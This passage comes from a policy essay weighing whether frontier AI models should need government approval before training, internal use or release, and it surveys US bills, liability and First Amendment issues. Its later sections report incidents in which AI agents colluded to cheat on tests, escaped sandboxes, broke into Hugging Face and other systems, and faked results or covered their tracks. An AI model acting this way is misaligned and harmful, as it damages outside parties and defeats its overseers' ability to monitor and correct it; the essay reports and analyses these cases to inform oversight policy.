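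Alder's 30 successes in 100 pathogen trials would show a dangerous ability, but a court might not find the risk "imminent" unless the government could point to someone planning an attack. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic responded by promising to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

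### Three designs in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would include Alder. Nobody could deploy such a model without taking part in the programme and giving the department the material it requests, including code, training data and weights. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, so a developer that ignored the rule for 90 days would owe at least $90 million, more than Alder's computing cost.

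But the bill sets no score that a model must reach. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks. The bill also doesn't clearly require the tests to finish before release, since a developer complies by participating and supplying what officials ask for. The sponsors partly want to collect evidence for later rules. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements.

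Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. It would require high-risk systems to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities and to receive federal approval before release. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would also need a charter and reapproval every 10 years. A new authority would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would approve larger ones.

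That last provision could turn a safety decision into a political one, because Congress could refuse a company for any reason. The framework also covers more than safety. It would separate AI developers from cloud and chip companies, give a union representative a board seat, and restrict the use of copyrighted works. Jayapal has not yet turned the framework into a bill. It doesn't define "AI company", so it's unclear who would need a charter.

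Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a different arrangement in September 2026. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a draft that would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators aimed to let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary could also send government auditors to test products, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

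If officials were too busy to examine Alder before its planned release, the developer could still release it under S. 2938, as long as it had joined the programme and answered any requests. It could also release Alder under a power to block, because nobody had issued an order. Under Jayapal's framework or the MONITOR Act, it would have to wait. A power to block therefore needs an authority that can spot a dangerous model quickly, while an approval rule needs one that can clear safe models without long delays.

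The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported a dispute over who should run the safety tests. By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Newsquawk, relaying a report by Punchbowl, said Anthropic had objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. The reported objection is in tension with the company's call in June for a power to block models, though its framework had also proposed limits on that power.

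Cruz now hopes for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills in early December, and the Senate draft was not among them.

### What counts as a new release

A release rule has to specify when an update to an approved model requires new approval. Suppose Alder's developer updates the model every two weeks. If each of the year's 26 updates needed a 30-day review, the reviews would take 780 days. But if updates were exempt, the developer could get approval for a weak version and then improve it without further review.

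American drug regulation sorts changes to a drug by how significant they are. A company needs approval before selling a drug made with a major change, must notify the FDA of a moderate one, and can list minor ones in its annual report. For medical devices, including those that contain AI, the FDA can also approve a plan for future changes.

Anthropic's framework offers a possible way to sort changes to AI models, although the company uses it to decide when a developer must publish a new system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. The developer would have to publish a new card for a model in general use if the model was materially more capable in one of the four risk categories than any earlier model, or if it had materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model that was at least as capable.

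Suppose an authority approved the model Alder after it gave real help in 1 of 100 pathogen trials, and the developer then fine-tuned a version on biology papers. If that version gave real help in 6 of 100 trials, it would need a new approval, while a version with a friendlier tone and the same result as the original would not. The developer has to repeat the test to tell the two cases apart, so even minor versions need a short check.

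S. 2938 would treat anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model as a developer, but doesn't define the phrase. A start-up that fine-tuned published Alder weights might owe the same duties as the company that spent $84 million on computing to train them.

Tools can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights. Alder might be harmless to computer networks when it can only write text, but able to break into them once it has a web browser and a machine to run code on. It would fall on the same side of a compute threshold in both cases. The approval would have to state which tools Alder had during testing, just as a drug's approval states the dose.

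Longer running time is easier to overlook. Suppose Alder produces a working software exploit in 2% of attempts, and the authority considers that acceptable. A user who can make 100 independent attempts has a chance of at least one success of

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

The true figure would probably be lower, because a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason. Even so, a test that allows one attempt is a poor measure of what an agent could do in a week. The authority could approve Alder for a limited number of attempts or hours per task, and the developer could enforce that limit on its own servers.

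Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer enforce any such limit, and users can remove the safeguards that the original review relied on. S. 2938 counts open-source release as deployment, but a developer that had already complied for its hosted service would not face a separate decision on releasing the weights. An approval rule would need to require that decision and base it on tests of the model without its safeguards.

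Anthropic's test also applies only to models released for "general access". A developer could give a more dangerous version to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, without needing a new card for it. The definition in S. 2938 is better because it covers any access outside the developer's custody.

### Models used only inside the company

Under a pure release rule, Alder's developer could use the model internally for as long as it liked. The definition of "deploy" in S. 2938 leaves out internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, has a similar gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of powerful systems that companies offer to others. But the break-in began during an internal test with an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's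 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The bill might therefore not have covered it.

A release rule could even encourage internal use. While waiting 90 days for a decision, the developer could use Alder to help build its successor. A company that expected a refusal might keep its best models for internal use only. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal deployment among the main challenges for approval regulation.

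Supporters can reply that lawmakers could combine a release rule with reporting duties for internal use. California already requires regular summaries of the risks from such use. Anthropic's framework would require a public risk report at least every six months, covering internal models substantially riskier than the released ones. S. 2938 could also do more about internal use than its definition of "deploy" suggests, because a company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run. The Department of Energy could ask for Alder's weights before release and fine the company for refusing, though it could not order the company to stop using the model.

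Six months is a long time between reports, however. If the developer published one on 1 March and began using Alder internally on 10 April, the next might not appear until 1 September. Alder's training took about 35 days, so the developer could use Alder to help train a successor before the public learned of the risk. Requiring notice within a few days of first internal use would eliminate much of this delay with little added burden, but officials would still need some power to act on what they learned.

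Several groups that want stronger release rules now also want checks on internal use. In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute called for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before either kind of deployment. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three current bills but warn that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

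Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also moved beyond supporting only a release rule. On 30 November he proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also asked Congress to bar developers from using a new frontier model to train its successors for 60 to 90 days, to give researchers more time for safety testing and security work, as The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports. If Alder were finished on 1 June, its developer could not use it to train a successor until 31 July at the earliest. Amodei's outline would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, so a developer could have to delay a training run even though it needed no permit to begin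 one.

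## The case against requiring permission

Most opponents of a permission requirement accept some checks on frontier AI, such as published safety plans and outside audits, and a few would let the government stop a dangerous model. They object to making developers wait for official approval. Their reasons concern the harm from delay, the power officials would gain, the burden on smaller companies and the US Constitution.

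### Delay and the lead over China

ITIF warned that the Sanders and Casar bill would sacrifice medical and economic benefits and also give China a strategic advantage, since China would not stop. The think tank gave no figures, and a ban would sacrifice far more than a review would. How much the warning about China applies to a review depends on how long the review would take compared with the American lead over China.

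Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A 30-day review would equal a third of Raschka's gap and about a sixth of Epoch's.

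This loss would not grow with each new model, because the developer can work on the next model while officials examine the current one. Suppose Alder is ready on 1 June and its successor on 1 December. With 30-day reviews, they come out on 1 July and 31 December, each 30 days late.

Release already lags behind development. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview internally for weeks before giving any partner access. Raschka compared public models, so his figure is a poor measure of the lead inside the laboratories. Requiring permission before training or internal use would slow development directly, while a release review could slow it a little by delaying the sales that help pay for the next training run.

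Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes this argument in financial terms. He says developers recover their costs in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins fall (quoted in Willison 2026). Suppose Alder could earn $5 million a day for 120 days before a rival matches it. If Alder had to wait 30 days and the rival did not, Alder would lose $150 million, more than the $84 million its developer spent on computing. If both had to wait, Alder would earn the same amount 30 days later. A Chinese rival outside the American rule would not wait, so the loss depends on who the closest competitor is.

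Delay can also lead to deaths or leave computers exposed. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them, and each week of delay leaves open flaws they could have fixed. But a public release gives attackers the model on the same day. An approval rule could reduce the harm from delay by letting selected defenders use the model under supervision during the review.

Longer reviews do more harm. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in ten months, and it used to take much longer. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Tomas Philipson and colleagues, 2008) examines laws that let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. It estimates that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. An understaffed AI regulator could do similar harm through delay,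 and a 90-day review would use up all of Raschka's gap.

thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, replies that federal testing has not appreciably slowed releases. That is encouraging, but those tests did not lead to a formal decision. An official who has to approve a model, and who will get the blame if it causes harm, has more reason to ask for another week.

### Officials with the power to refuse

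An authority that can refuse permission can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, raised this concern after the White House opposed wider access to Mythos Preview. As thezvi reports, Chilson thought the decision itself did little harm but set a troubling precedent, because informal, arbitrary decisions favour well-connected companies and can be worse than formal regulation. The James Madison Institute, which prefers voluntary testing, warned that officials could hold models "hostage for political concessions". They might, for example, demand to know why a model disagrees with federal policy.

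Ball objected to the secrecy, arguing that classified tests run by the intelligence agencies could lead to the government controlling who may use frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026), he said he would be concerned whichever party held the presidency. OpenAI, which gains from fewer limits on its releases, had recently hired him, but he had questioned mandatory vetting before then. In May, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require vetting.

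The events of 2026 show that officials had room for favouritism, but they don't prove that it happened. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the chief executive of Amazon, which sells its own models, prompted the Fable 5 directive by raising concerns with the White House. But Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) notes that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, denied any link between the directive and the government's earlier dispute with Anthropic.

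Broadcasting offers clearer evidence that the threat of losing a licence can be expensive even if the regulator never refuses one. In 1972 President Nixon said on a White House tape that the *Washington Post* would have trouble renewing its television licences. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon, then contested the licence renewals of the company's two Florida stations. The stations kept their licences, but the publisher, Katharine Graham, later put the legal costs at well over $1 million.

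Supporters of approval reply that clear rules would reduce this danger. thezvi thinks officials improvised in 2026 because Congress had not prepared an orderly process. He would accept a formal process that covered only the largest models and was designed to be hard to abuse. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarises one of Ball's complaints, that nobody knows what a company must do to get a model cleared. A published limit of 2 successes in 100 pathogen trials would answer that complaint.

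Published rules would still leave officials some discretion. They would choose the tests, judge dangers that no test covers and decide when an application is complete, so they could delay a critic's model without refusing it. Lawmakers could provide that a model counts as approved if officials miss the deadline for a decision. This would protect developers from deliberate delay, but it could also let a dangerous model through when officials had too much work to review it in time.

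Another safeguard is to require a judge's agreement. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. These limits would make political punishment much harder, but officials would have to prove the danger before they could act.

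### Fixed costs and new competitors

A review costs a small company almost as much as a large one. If testing, lawyers and staff cost $10 million per model, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of it on each approval, while one with $100 million spends 10%. The Abundance Institute therefore expects a pre-approval rule to keep out new competitors. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made a related point about inconsistent state laws, but it gives no figures.

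Research on other industries supports part of this claim:

- Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States fell from about 40 a year to about 16 after the 1962 law required approval. Henry Grabowski and colleagues later found a smaller decline in Britain over similar years, so the law probably explains only part of the fall.
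- Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) examined high-risk medical devices. The first device of a new type spent 34% longer in approval than later ones, or 7.2 months, and small firms were less likely to be first.
- Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), studied the European Union's privacy law. It led about a third of the apps on Google's store to leave, and the entry of new apps fell by half.

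Stern also found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that they fell once the regulator published objective guidelines. That is a reason for AI regulators to publish their approval criteria before the first application arrives. The privacy law complicates the case against requiring approval, because it doesn't require apps to get permission before launch. Disclosure and audit duties can discourage entry too.

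Supporters of approval would exempt smaller companies. The computing for Alder alone cost $84 million, so any company that can build it can probably afford a $10 million review, and the price of chips keeps out far more competitors than the review would. But like any fixed threshold, the exemption would become outdated, because cheaper training would let a small company build a dangerous model without a review.

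### Prior restraint and the status of model weights

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule or order that stops people from speaking before a court has found their speech unlawful. The government can punish someone for a libel after publication, but it can rarely stop a newspaper from printing it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required strict safeguards for film licensing. The censor must decide quickly, and to block a film it must go to court and carry the burden of proof. The court must then rule promptly.

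These limits apply to a frontier model only if releasing it counts as speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software, and posting it online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be expression, and that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gave officials too much discretion and lacked adequate safeguards.

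Bernstein's victory is a weaker precedent than it may seem. The judges expressly left open whether the machine-readable form of a program is speech. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the rules. A third appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges treated the program as speech but let the government regulate what it did when someone ran it.

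Scholars disagree about how the First Amendment applies to AI. Alan Rozenshtein, in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), argues that weights differ from source code because people don't read them or use them to exchange ideas. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's answers aren't protected, since no person intends to say them. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the answers generally are protected, largely because users have a right to receive information and to use AI in creating their own speech.

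A rule requiring permission to train Alder would probably be the easiest to defend, because training the model publishes nothing. A rule requiring permission to release a hosted service is more open to legal challenge, especially if officials could refuse a model because of the opinions in its output. A ban on publishing weights without a licence is the closest to Bernstein's case, although the comparison would fail under Rozenshtein's argument. A rule requiring permission to publish a new training method would be the hardest to defend, because research papers are plainly speech.

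The constitutional argument is stronger against a badly designed rule than against permission requirements in general. Congress could make a release rule more likely to survive a constitutional challenge by limiting it to measured dangers such as pathogen design, setting a short deadline, and making the government defend every refusal in court. Those changes would also address much of Ball's and Chilson's concern about discretion.

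### Licensed auditors in place of permission

Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models. As SmarterX describes his plan, government-certified auditors would check whether each developer follows its own published safety framework. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a detailed version of this approach as a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

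Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish and follow a safety framework, as in California. They would also hire an "independent verification organization", an outside auditor licensed by CAISI. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the auditor would check whether the company followed its framework and assess whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. That assessment would fill the gap that vague frameworks leave in California's law.

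Suppose Alder's developer has a framework that would allow release despite the 30 successes in 100 pathogen trials. An auditor could report to CAISI that the framework is inadequate and refer violations to the attorney general, who could seek fines of up to $1 million a day and a court order. But the developer could release Alder without waiting for the auditor's approval. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audits would take place every six months, so one could come well after the release.

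The developer would choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The draft would also protect auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Few firms might accept the work without that protection, since one mistake could bankrupt them, but it would leave the loss of the licence as the main penalty for a careless audit. People harmed by Alder could still sue its developer, because the draft preserves ordinary common-law claims.

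King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, favours licensed auditors because their methods can change with the technology, whereas Congress would have to amend technical standards written into a statute. He was writing about the FRONTIER Act, the bill that grew out of the draft's safety provisions.

### Where the House bills stood at the end of November

The sponsors split the June draft into separate bills because up to eight committees would have had to consider it. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act separately on 23 July, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

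The new bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and classes their developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines "large" developers as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and "very large" developers as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Large developers need an annual audit of whether they follow their framework, but only very large ones need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough. If Alder's developer had spent $2 billion on AI in those three years, no licensed auditor would have to judge whether its framework was good enough.

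The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power missing from the summary of the June draft. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

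The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The next day Trahan published a summary of a revised version. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the original would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, whereas the revision would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

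The rival proposals had not advanced much further. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also published their outline on 19 November and were still asking for comments. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties, an emergency power to stop dangerous models and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wanted a vote before the session ended. Broadband Breakfast reported that he was also drafting a testing and audit bill. Like the Sanders and Casar bill, any of these that doesn't pass by January will have to start again.

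### A harm too large to compensate

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm it would have to pay for, but this stops working once the harm exceeds everything the company owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose another 90 days of safety work on Alder would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

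$5 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $5 billion.

The delay would cost the developer $450 million, the same as the 90-day refusal described earlier, so society gains from the wait. But a developer worth $200 billion can lose at most that much in court, which makes its expected liability $200 million. It would do better financially to release Alder at once, even if courts worked perfectly and investigators could trace the pandemic to the model.

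Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggests a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts could award extra damages after a smaller accident that might easily have become a catastrophe, so the company would pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it caused. This helps only if a smaller accident comes first. Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for the risk before any accident, but no insurer could cover $5 trillion. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and share a pool for larger claims, and they still need a licence.

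Auditors could find the danger before anyone is hurt, but the test in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) might still allow it. The test treats risk reduction as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If Alder's expected benefits were $20 billion, an auditor could accept the $5 billion in expected harm. A legislature might reasonably reject that tradeoff, because the people who would die in a pandemic may not be the ones who benefit from Alder.

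The emergency power is the strongest part of the alternative because the Secretary could act before anyone died. A licensed auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", so, as with Anthropic's draft bill, it is unclear whether Alder's pathogen results would qualify. If they did, the Secretary could shut down a hosted service within days. But if the developer had published Alder's weights on the day of release, the order would not affect anyone who had already downloaded them.

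## Where the danger begins and whether a review can find it

Much of the disagreement over pre-approval depends on two factual questions. The first is whether a frontier model can do serious harm before release. If it can't, requiring permission to train one adds cost but little safety. The second is whether reviewers can recognise a dangerous model in the time they have. If they can't, an approval rule will mostly cause delay.

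### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of harm by a model that only its developer could use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to training. In May and June the company began reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI meant many of the agents in these runs to work alone and offline. On 12 May one of them left a note for the others, and by 26 May an agent had reached the internet.

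A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. Staff repaired the affected service and resumed cybersecurity tests. Agents that got stuck on the tests then looked for the answers elsewhere. About 1,200 agents worked together to cheat, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), and from 10 July some of them broke into Hugging Face.

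The victim, Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion before the developer, OpenAI, did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that the company had stopped an intrusion by AI agents but did not know whose they were. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, and OpenAI connected it to the intrusion the next day. That was nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and almost ten weeks after the first note.

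The agents obtained a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) found that they had also used four accounts on four other services. The agents gained control of a research cluster inside OpenAI, and The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that some of the company's internal data was exposed to the public internet. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

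This harmed outsiders, but the harm was far below what New York's original bill treated as critical. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who estimate that the computing for OpenAI's investigation cost $4 million to $15 million. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was more alarmed by the trend than by the damage. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

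### What the incidents show about training

The break-in is poor evidence that pre-training is dangerous in itself. A model in pre-training predicts text and has no tools to act with. The main danger at that stage is theft of the model's weights, and the published accounts of the break-in do not describe any such theft.

Reinforcement learning is different because agents act on real computers while they learn, so it can do harm during training. The unauthorised communication started during training, and OpenAI found that it became more frequent as one of the runs went on. The attack on Hugging Face came later, during testing.

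A rule requiring permission only before release would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI never intended to release it. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, during its 13-day preview, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, the day before the attack began. The review did not establish how Sol would behave inside the company with its safeguards reduced.

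Nobody could have predicted the agents' collaboration from a training plan. Requiring permission before training might still have helped, but only if officials had asked the right questions, such as whether OpenAI's monitoring covered its cybersecurity tests, which it did not. OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A general security rule could have required the same monitoring.

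OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models under test broke into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

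The earliest of the three cases dated from April, and Anthropic found it in July. Rep. Casar's office complains in a letter that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught these incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January.

All four, and the attack on Hugging Face, happened during safety tests of the kind Anthropic regularly runs before release. Government testers have had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. An approval rule would require more tests like these, so it would also need to set security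 standards for the testers.

The models in these tests ran with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software and found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic concluded that the cyber filters on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. The models posed a greater risk of such accidents in the laboratory than in public use, but not a greater risk of deliberate misuse.

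### Unreleased models at work

The companies use a larger group of unreleased models for ordinary internal work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and which appears to be more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that its staff use both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it has no plans to release Model 2.

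These models already speed up research. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company added to its production systems, and that AI assistance made its AI research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, highlights the company's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview.

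This evidence about internal deployment shows that a model can have large effects before release, and that a developer can benefit from it without ever releasing it. It doesn't show that training Model 2 was dangerous. But training and internal deployment are hard to separate when one model helps build the next. If Alder wrote some of its successor's training data, a flaw in Alder could pass to the successor, and a rule on Alder's internal use would also affect how the developer trains later models.

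METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, sometimes faking results or trying to cover their tracks.

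By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about newer models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

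The sources were anonymous, and the article gives no test results that an outsider could check. Even so, the article weakens the case for a rule that covers only release. People inside the companies are discussing a proposal to keep future frontier models for internal use, which such a rule would not cover. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

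The same spokesperson said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security first. This is the 2026 evidence that bears most directly on the start of training, and it supports a security requirement at that point more than it supports a review of the model's predicted abilities.

### How long reviewers have had

Reviewers of frontier models have usually had days or weeks to test them. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

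A short review can end without a verdict. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) records that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, received one early version on 24 January and another on 26 January. Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo decided it could learn little without substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got access.

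Government institutes seldom publish how long they had with a model. The American order of June 2026 allows up to 30 days, and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted less than half that. Fable 5 was tested for thousands of hours, but that is the total for all testers, so we can infer little from it about how many days any one of them had.

Access has improved in some recent reviews. For its risk report, METR saw the internal models' full written reasoning and a wide range of confidential information over four weeks. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff.

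The companies controlled what the public would learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring system, but the evaluators could publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. In METR's four-company study, any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public knowing. METR, which depends on good relationships with the companies it examines, also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

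These are weaknesses of voluntary review more than of review in general, because a government reviewer with legal powers would not need to be so accommodating. Lack of time would affect both voluntary and government reviews. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside account of the Hugging Face incident, had three authors. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI limited them to the week of the attack and let them into its offices for only a few days.

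The three investigators could not read all the records in the time they had, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the main problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' explanations. More time or staff would have reduced this dependence.

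METR has better terms for its investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR may examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Eight weeks is almost twice as long as the whole federal review period, even though METR is investigating a handful of known events and a pre-release review has to look for unknown ones.

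### What reviews have changed

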